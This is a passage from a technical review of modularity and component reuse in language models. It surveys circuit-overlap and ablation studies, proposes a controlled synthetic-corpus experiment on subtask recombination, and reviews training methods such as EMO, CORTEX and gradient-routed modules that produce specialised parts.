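The median overlap was 15% between two formal circuits and 11% between a formal and a functional one, so grammar did not have a region of its own. Nearly all the connections that appeared in every circuit joined one MLP module to another, and they occurred throughout the depth of the model. The circuits for simple arithmetic and for choosing a later year also did not overlap especially much, although both tasks involve numbers.

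The results of Hanna and colleagues may conflict less with those of Han and colleagues than they seem to. Hanna and colleagues counted all the connections a task needs, whereas Han and colleagues counted only the most influential neurons and found less separation between domains when they included more neurons. Han and colleagues also compared four domains, whereas Hanna and colleagues compared two groups, and the functional group mixed several kinds of reasoning that may use different neurons.

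Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. A circuit for one formal task recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, but only 1% to 5% when one task was formal and the other functional. Circuits made of individual neurons separated the two kinds of task more cleanly. They argue that this measure deserves weight because it accounts for how much each connection matters.

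For MVG, however, a whole circuit's performance on another task is the wrong measure. The circuits for G1 and G2 can share all 11 gates and 20 of their 22 wires, yet a G1 circuit gets half of G2's patterns wrong, which is no better than guessing. Reuse of this kind should produce high overlap and poor performance on the other task. The data of Hanna and colleagues show a fainter version of this pattern. The name task, the colour task and the task of tracking objects in boxes had an average overlap of 27%, against a median of 11% for all pairs, but this grouping was much less clear when the circuits were tested on each other's tasks. The overlap also extends the finding of Merullo and colleagues to five newer models, although a 27% overlap in connections is far below a 78% overlap in heads.

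The choice of importance measure can change which specialised neurons a study finds. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a search for neurons specific to English and to Chinese in 17 models, using gradient times activation to measure importance. Disabling the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but disabling the English neurons did not clearly hurt English more in 12 of the 17. Under a different importance measure, the asymmetry between the languages reversed, though some language-specific structure was present under both measures.

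### Overlap before training

An overlap of 12.9% is meaningful only relative to the overlap in a model without learned modules. Chance is one possible baseline, but it may be far too low. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia-family model from scratch and applied attribution patching before training, when all the weights were random, and at every training step.

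Li and Li compared two tasks that both test determiner–noun agreement, one with regular plurals ("these boys") and one with irregular plurals ("these axes"). In the untrained network, the lists of the top 1% of neurons for each task already had 15.3% of their neurons in common, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Li and Li also set a floor of 4.2%, the average overlap at the first step between each of these tasks and a version with an adjective before the noun. The untrained overlap was 3.6 times that floor.

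A random network can produce overlap because it still passes its input forward. In both tasks, the two versions of a sentence differ by the same change from "this" to "these", so neurons that respond to it can rank highly for both. Around 40% of the highly ranked neurons were in the first layer. Li and Li have no full explanation for the overlap, and their tests of which sentence feature matters gave conflicting results.

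Training still added much more overlap than the network started with. The overlap stayed between 13% and 16% for the first 17 steps, jumped at about step 19 and again at step 80, and reached 53% to 61%. Of the 2,303 neurons that were ever in the shared group, only 165 were in it at both step 24 and step 80. Physical reasoning tasks, which the model was not yet learning, overlapped with each other no more than with tasks from other domains. Li and Li also cite a report that physical-reasoning modules appear in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model but not in the 1.4-billion one. The Pythia models were trained on the same data, so if this is right, the difference comes from model size, not the text.

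These results come from one small model, two training runs and at most 165 steps, or about 350 million tokens, which is less than a thousandth of the run that Donaghy and colleagues describe. The 15.3% is also not comparable to the 12.9% of Han and colleagues, because it measures overlap between two nearly identical tasks, uses longer lists and divides by the length of one list instead of the combined total. Li and Li go too far in concluding that, because the partition exists before learning, avoiding interference cannot be the origin of modules. Early overlap between two kinds of plural is very different from a division between language and social reasoning.

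Their baseline still seriously challenges other measurements. Han and colleagues compared their models with GPT-2 but did not report the overlap in untrained copies of the six models. The semantic controls partly fill this gap, but they measure how similar the prompts are, not how random weights respond to them. The ablation results are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because an untrained network has no skill for ablation to remove.

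### From finished models back to pretraining

All six models in Han and colleagues' study had been instruction-tuned, so their modules could have formed or sharpened after pretraining. Han and colleagues cite three earlier works for the view that instruction tuning largely preserves a model's circuits. In one of these, Hanna and colleagues tested only models without instruction tuning and only speculated that tuned models would give similar results. This problem affects the evidence on agreement less, because only one of Kryvosheieva and colleagues' seven models has "instruct" in its name. Merullo and colleagues' GPT-2 Medium was also purely pretrained.

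The domains come from neuroscience, not from the training text. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of their tasks on the brain networks they assigned them to. They also told the clustering algorithm to produce four groups, so its success shows that tasks fall into the expected groups, but not that four is the natural number. MVG makes no prediction about physical or social reasoning as such. Its modules would match subtasks such as agreement or division, which might be much smaller than a domain or serve several domains at once. The finding that arithmetic in digits and in words uses many of the same neurons bears more directly on MVG than the separation of arithmetic from social reasoning. Gradient interference, the explanation Han and colleagues prefer, predicts separate domains whether or not their subtasks recombine.

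None of these studies varied the training corpus to see whether the modules changed. Han and colleagues studied models from four families, but all had trained on broad mixtures of text, so the study had no comparison model whose text recombined its subtasks less. The comparison across languages comes closest, because some pairs of languages share more structure than others. But it is a correlation within a single model, and languages with similar grammar, such as Czech and Serbo-Croatian, often have similar vocabulary too. AlKhamissi and colleagues leave open whether the training data or the training objective causes specialised units to emerge.

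## Designing an experiment that settles the question

Testing whether varied text causes component reuse requires training networks on corpora that differ only in how much they recombine their subtasks. Comparing finished models cannot settle the question, because models from different developers also differ in size, architecture and later training. Outsiders also do not know which combinations of subtasks appeared in a finished model's pretraining data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) raises this problem for tests of new combinations and avoids it by controlling which combinations appear in training and in testing.

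The design below is a proposal that follows the same principle. Its sizes are illustrative, and nobody seems to have run it.

### Two corpora that differ in recombination

The corpora are synthetic, so the experimenter knows every subtask. Each document contains eight problems. A problem lists eight fields of two digits from 0 to 4, such as 31 04 22 10 41 11 20 34, followed by a one-digit answer. Each field has its own subtask, a rule that multiplies the two digits by fixed numbers, adds the products and keeps the remainder after division by five. Subtask 1 might add its digits, so that 31 gives 4. Subtask 5 might add the first digit to twice the second, so that 41 gives 6, which has remainder 1.

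Every document uses two subtasks, and the answer is the sum of their results. If the document uses subtasks 1 and 5, the answer to this problem is 5. A single prediction depends on both subtasks, just as G1 depends on both of its XORs. The network trains on every token, as in pretraining, and the random digits add the same unavoidable loss to every run.

Eight subtasks, numbered around a circle, make 28 possible pairs. The recombined corpus omits the eight pairs of neighbours (1–2, 2–3 and so on, round to 8–1) and uses the other 20 equally often, so each subtask has five partners. The control corpus uses only the four pairs of opposites (1–5, 2–6, 3–7 and 4–8), so each subtask always has the same partner.

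Each subtask is equally common in both corpora. If every subtask has $k$ partners, there are $8k/2=4k$ pairs, because each pair involves two subtasks. A given subtask belongs to $k$ of them, so its share of the documents is

$$\frac{k}{4k}=\frac14,$$

whatever the value of $k$. For a run of 40,000 steps with 256 documents each, the numbers are:

| | Recombined corpus | Control corpus |
|---|---|---|
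| Pairs in training | 20 | 4 |
| Partners per subtask | 5 | 1 |
| Documents per subtask | 2,560,000 | 2,560,000 |
| Documents per pair | 512,000 | 2,560,000 |

The corpora differ in how many partners each subtask has, and therefore in how often each pair occurs. Both corpora contain the opposite pairs and neither contains the neighbouring pairs, so the experimenter can run the same tests on every network.

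Recombination increases the number of cases a tangled solution must cover. A network that treats each pair of subtasks as one operation must give the right answer for 625 combinations of four digits per pair, or 2,500 cases in the control corpus and 12,500 in the recombined one. In either corpus, a network that handles the subtasks separately needs only 25 cases for each of the eight, plus a way to add two results.

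Some pairs may be easier to learn together than others for reasons unrelated to recombination. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) reports that training on several arithmetic tasks together let models 2.5 times smaller master the hardest ones, but only when the tasks shared the right structure. The experimenter should therefore assign the rules to the fields at random, separately for each random seed.

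### Schedules, cues and the number of runs

The recombined and control corpora each need three schedules. In the shuffled schedule, every batch contains documents from all the training pairs, as in ordinary pretraining. In the other two, every batch contains documents from only one pair, which stays the same for a goal period of 20 or 500 steps. A run of 40,000 steps contains 2,000 short periods or 80 long ones.

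The order of the pairs matters because a network forgets more of a subtask the longer it trains without it. The 20 pairs of the recombined corpus can be split into five sets of four, with every subtask occurring exactly once in each set. The opposite pairs form one of these sets. If the schedule goes through one set at a time, every subtask comes up once in every four goal periods, as in the control corpus.

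The two goal periods test different possibilities. In the linear model of Kashtan and colleagues, very fast switching has the same effect as averaging the goals, so 20-step periods may give the same result as shuffling. Long periods give the network time to adapt to one pair and lose some of its skill on the others.

Half of the runs include a task cue, two tokens at the start of each document that name its subtasks. In the other half, two blank tokens replace the cue, and the network has to infer the subtasks from the solved problems earlier in the document.

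Two corpora, three schedules and two cue conditions make 12 cells, or 60 runs with five seeds per cell. A transformer with four layers and 1,024 MLP neurons per layer, about three million weights in total, would be large enough for these problems and need little compute to train. All 12 networks of a given seed should start from the same weights, so that each recombined network has a control that started from the same point.

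With only five seeds, all five recombined networks in a cell would score higher than their twins one time in 32 even if recombination had no effect. Across six such comparisons, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 17%. The experimenter should therefore name the shuffled schedule with a cue as the most important comparison in advance, because it most resembles pretraining on text that shows which task applies.

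### What to measure

To measure component reuse, the experimenter trains a copy of each finished network on a neighbouring pair, such as 1–2, until it solves that pair. Attribution patching can then list the 41 neurons (the top 1%) that matter most for subtask 1, using problems that differ in a single digit of field 1. If the network reuses its old components, the list for the new pair should resemble the list for the pair 1–5 before the extra training. Both corpora contain the pair 1–5, so the comparison is the same for every network.

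Let $O_{\text{same}}$ be this overlap, and let $O_{\text{diff}}$ be the overlap between the lists for subtasks 1 and 5 within the pair 1–5. The reuse score is

$$R=(O_{\text{same}}-O_{\text{diff}})_{\text{trained}}-(O_{\text{same}}-O_{\text{diff}})_{\text{untrained}}.$$

Subtracting $O_{\text{diff}}$ penalises a network that uses the same neurons for everything. The untrained term uses the network's starting weights, because Li and Li found substantial overlap before any training. If the overlaps are 40% and 10% after training and 25% and 15% before it, $R$ is (40 − 10) − (25 − 15) = 20 percentage points.

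In the ablation test, the experimenter replaces the activations of subtask 1's neurons with their averages and checks what else the network can still do. Accuracy on 2–6, 3–7 and 4–8, which both corpora contain, measures the damage to unrelated tasks. Damage to subtask 1's partner, subtask 5, is more revealing. If the digits in field 5 change so that subtask 5's result rises from 1 to 3, the network's answer should still rise by 2. A network that has merged subtasks 1 and 5 will fail this test.

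The last measure is the number of training steps the network needs to reach 90% accuracy on a neighbouring pair, starting from a fresh copy of its final weights. Training each of the 60 networks on eight pairs takes 480 short runs, which also produce the networks used for the reuse score. A network may solve the new pair with no extra training, so the results should also include accuracy at step zero.

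The reuse score depends on the unit of analysis. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) looked for parts of a language model that mattered for at least half of the inputs to a single task. Median reuse was 88.6% for circuits of whole components but 3.9% for circuits of individual neurons. The proposed experiment should therefore average each neuron's score over hundreds of problems and repeat the analysis for attention heads. The paper also found that reuse in OLMo-2-1B was highest within the first 32 billion tokens of pretraining and then declined, so measuring only at the end could miss an early effect.

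Overlapping lists do not prove that the shared neurons do the same job. According to *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026), an attention head that serves several tasks may respond to different facts in each, and its output may affect later components differently. To test for this, the experimenter copies the activations of subtask 1's neurons from a 1–5 problem where subtask 1's result is 3 into a 1–2 problem where it is 0. If the neurons carry subtask 1's result in both problems, the answer should rise by 3.

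### How the experiment could mislead

The recombined networks might learn more slowly, since they train on each pair a fifth as often. A network with a higher loss may have less structure because it has learned less. The experimenter can therefore report comparisons between checkpoints with equal accuracy as well as between checkpoints with equal numbers of training steps.

Without a cue, a network identifies the pair more slowly in the recombined corpus, where there are more pairs to tell apart. After one solved problem, a wrong pair with no subtask in common with the right one still fits with probability 0.136, the chance that two independent sums are equal. A wrong pair that shares one subtask still fits with probability 0.2. The control corpus has three wrong pairs, none of which shares a subtask with the right one. The recombined corpus has eight that share one and 11 that share none.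 The expected number of wrong pairs that still fit after $n$ solved problems is therefore

$$3(0.136)^n \quad\text{and}\quad 8(0.2)^n+11(0.136)^n$$

in the control and recombined corpora respectively.

| Solved problems so far | Control corpus | Recombined corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 3.10 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.017 |

Differences in accuracy on the first few problems would thus partly reflect this ambiguity. It nearly disappears from the fifth problem onwards, so accuracy comparisons should use only the last four answers in each document. If each document had only one problem and no cue, a shuffled network could never do well, and comparing the schedules would be meaningless.

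Sparsity may also raise a measure of modularity. If few neurons in a network are active, those neurons appear on every list, and $O_{\text{same}}$ rises even though nothing separates the subtasks. $O_{\text{diff}}$ partly corrects for this. The ablation test also needs a comparison with random groups of neurons whose weights have the same total size. All 60 runs should use the same weight decay, because penalties on weights changed structure so much in the networks of Shi and colleagues. Repeating the experiment with a penalty on the absolute size of weights would double the runs to 120.

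Supposing the experimenter avoids these problems, the possible outcomes would favour different views:

| Outcome | View it favours |
|---|---|
| Recombined networks reuse neurons more than their twins, even when shuffled and cued | A fixed mixture can do the work of modularly varying goals (MVG) |
| The advantage appears only with goal periods | Switching itself matters, and shuffled pretraining lacks it |
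| The advantage appears only without a cue | Conflict between goals matters, so clearly labelled text should have little effect |
| Both corpora produce equally separate, reusable parts | Subtasks separate because their inputs vary independently, and recombination adds little |
| Recombined networks learn new pairs faster but do not reuse neurons | Recombination helps generalisation without producing modules |
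| No difference on any measure | Recombination has little effect, at least in networks this small |

Separation could well be equal in both corpora. In the control corpus, the results of subtasks 1 and 5 vary independently and occur in every combination. Dorrell and colleagues' theory would therefore predict separate units for them under its assumptions, even though the subtasks are always paired the same way. Under Kashtan and Alon's fixed goal, subtask results also varied independently and occurred in every combination, but the circuits did not become modular.

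### Studies that changed the data or its order

The closest study of recombination used images. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* trained networks from scratch to report two properties of a picture, such as colour and shape, and varied the share of possible combinations in the training set. It measured how closely the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector matched the network's internal representation of a picture.

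With under 10% of the combinations, a simple classifier could not reliably read the properties from the network. Between 25% and 75%, it could read them, but the additive structure was still incomplete. Above 75%, the additive description explained more than 80% of the variation, the colour and shape vectors were nearly at right angles, and accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets. Recombination therefore changed the internal structure of these networks. That structure consisted of directions, so the study does not show that the networks formed separate or reusable groups of units.

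The proposal uses 20 of 28 pairs (71%), which is below the 75% threshold. That threshold may not carry over from pictures to arithmetic, but a third corpus would guard against a misleading null result. It could use 24 pairs (86%), omitting 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, so that each subtask has six partners and still appears in a quarter of the documents. This would add 30 runs.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers by next-token prediction on synthetic data with known hidden factors. When the factors were independent given the preceding text, the networks represented each in its own set of directions. Such a representation needs far fewer dimensions than one that gives every combination of factor values its own direction. Networks also tended to learn this representation early in training when noise or hidden dependencies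 between the factors made it less accurate. If small transformers separate factors by default, the control networks in the proposed experiment may do so too.

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) came close to testing component reuse in a controlled corpus in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*. They trained a network on invented data that imitated programming. Three "functions" determined the pattern of symbols, eight "languages" determined which tokens represented them, and every function appeared in every language. After training, they took a prompt that specified neither a function nor a language and added two changes to the network's stored activations, one for the function, estimated from other languages, and one for the language, estimated from other functions.

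This edit produced the intended combination in 99% of trials in networks whose attention reached back only eight tokens, but in 9% of trials in networks with unrestricted attention and nearly the same loss. Christensen and colleagues edited only a run of blank tokens after the prompt, and they note that the unrestricted networks may store a reusable representation elsewhere. Networks with the same training corpus and nearly the same loss can therefore score very differently, which is a reason for the proposed experiment to examine every layer and position.

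Christensen and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction on data with shared mechanisms is enough to produce reusable structure. But they trained all their networks on such data, so the experiment does not show what a corpus without shared mechanisms would have produced. They also say the experiment does not establish the cause of similar representations in large language models.

For the effect of goal periods, the nearest evidence comes from Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*. Their network added up the outputs of several weight matrices, each multiplied by a number called a gate:

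$$y=\sum_{p} c^{p}\,W^{p}x.$$

Gradient descent adjusted both the matrices $W^p$ and the gates $c^p$. Training alternated between tasks in blocks, and the input did not indicate the current task. In the main version, the gates learned faster than the matrices, and an extra loss term kept the gates positive and limited their total. Over several blocks, each matrix came to perform one task, and the network then adapted to each switch mainly by changing its gates. Without the faster gate learning and the extra loss term, both matrices relearned the current task after every switch.

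Sandbrink and colleagues then varied the block length while keeping total training constant. Specialisation increased with block length, which surprised them because one might expect each block to undo the effects of the last. In Kashtan and colleagues' linear model, by contrast, modular structure disappeared when each goal lasted too long. This difference is a good reason to include both short and long goal periods. However, the matrices in Sandbrink and colleagues' network specialised in whole tasks, and ordinary pretraining has no fast, bounded gates. They did obtain similar gating in a plain two-layer linear network, but only after giving its second layer a faster learning rate and an extra penalty.

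Other recent work varies the text or its order without examining the models' internal structure. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on 100,000-word corpora taken from the surroundings of 1, 3, 10 or 18 children, and tests them on new language. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varies how many sentence templates express each fact and measures generalisation. *When Context Sticks* (2026) compares sequential, mixed and random orders of training tasks, but it studies interference when a trained model learns from examples in its input. Adding the proposed measures of reuse to experiments like these would be a first step that takes little extra work.

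### Training methods that produce modules

Several groups have changed the training procedure to produce modules in language models. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) did this with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. They trained two 14-billion-parameter models on the same trillion tokens. Each model had 128 experts and used eight per token. In the ordinary model, the router could send a token to any of the experts. In EMO, the router first selected a pool of experts for the whole document and could send its tokens only to experts in that pool. The pool's size varied at random between documents, and no label indicated what a document was about.

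The two complete models performed similarly. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, EMO scored 42.8% and the ordinary model 42.4%. Wang and colleagues then deleted all but the experts most relevant to a subject. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO's score fell by about one percentage point and the ordinary model's by about 10. With an eighth left, EMO's fell by about three points and the ordinary model's by about 15.

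They also grouped tokens by the experts that processed them. In EMO the groups matched topics such as health, US politics and film reviews. In the ordinary model they matched types of word, such as prepositions and proper names. Both models had trained on the same text, so the difference came from the rule about pools.

Wang and colleagues also tested applying the rule only to the last 50 billion tokens of an otherwise ordinary run. With 16 experts, that model scored 35.4% on MMLU, compared with 39.9% for a model trained with the rule throughout.

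CORTEX, the method of Meng and colleagues, does something similar for dense models, which have no separate experts. It needs a domain label for each training example. To check the result, Meng and colleagues removed one specialised module at a time and measured the increase in loss. For comparison, they trained a version with a fixed, random assignment of weights to modules.

| Model | Method | Increase in loss on the module's own domain | Increase on other domains |
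|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | CORTEX | 0.190 | 0.006 |
| 160 million parameters | Random assignment | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-32B | CORTEX | 0.166 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-32B | Random assignment | 0.030 | 0.010 |

Disabling a CORTEX module in the smaller model did about 30 times as much damage to its own domain as to the others. Adding a module shared by all domains raised that model's average accuracy from 95.6% to 97.6% and made the specialised modules more selective.

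Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used labels to decide which weights learn from which text. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject, such as virology. Text on that subject updates those neurons more often than the general weights, so deleting the neurons later removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject. In a test on children's stories, one such model closely matched five separate models, each trained without some of the topics. The method worked for models with 50 million to five billion parameters.

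These results are evidence that ordinary pretraining does not produce a separate module for each subject that a user can remove or run alone. If it did, the ordinary mixture-of-experts model would have performed much better after losing three quarters of its experts. But a network without such modules could still reuse its parts extensively. If one expert handled dates, another division and another grammatical agreement, and documents on every subject used all of them, a history exam would need experts from all over the model, and keeping only a quarter of them would greatly harm performance. In this respect, an expert for prepositions, which is useful in documents of every kind, looks more like an XOR gate in Kashtan and Alon's circuits than an expert for film reviews does.

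Parts can also specialise without being able to work alone. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) trained image networks with an extra, label-free loss that made groups of neurons compete for each image. When only the winning group was active during training, the groups specialised and could work alone. When all the groups stayed active, they still specialised but came to depend on one another. Ordinary language models could well resemble the second case, since Han and colleagues found neurons that mattered mainly for one domain in models not trained to be modular.

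The comparisons in the CORTEX table cannot settle the question either. The random version also restricts which text updates which weights, so it is not an ordinary model, and Meng and colleagues' ordinary dense model has no assigned modules to remove. EMO is better suited to this test because Wang and colleagues have released both EMO and an ordinary model. Someone could take a subtask such as division, find the experts each model needs for it in receipts and in recipes, and check whether the ordinary model uses the same experts for both more often than EMO does.
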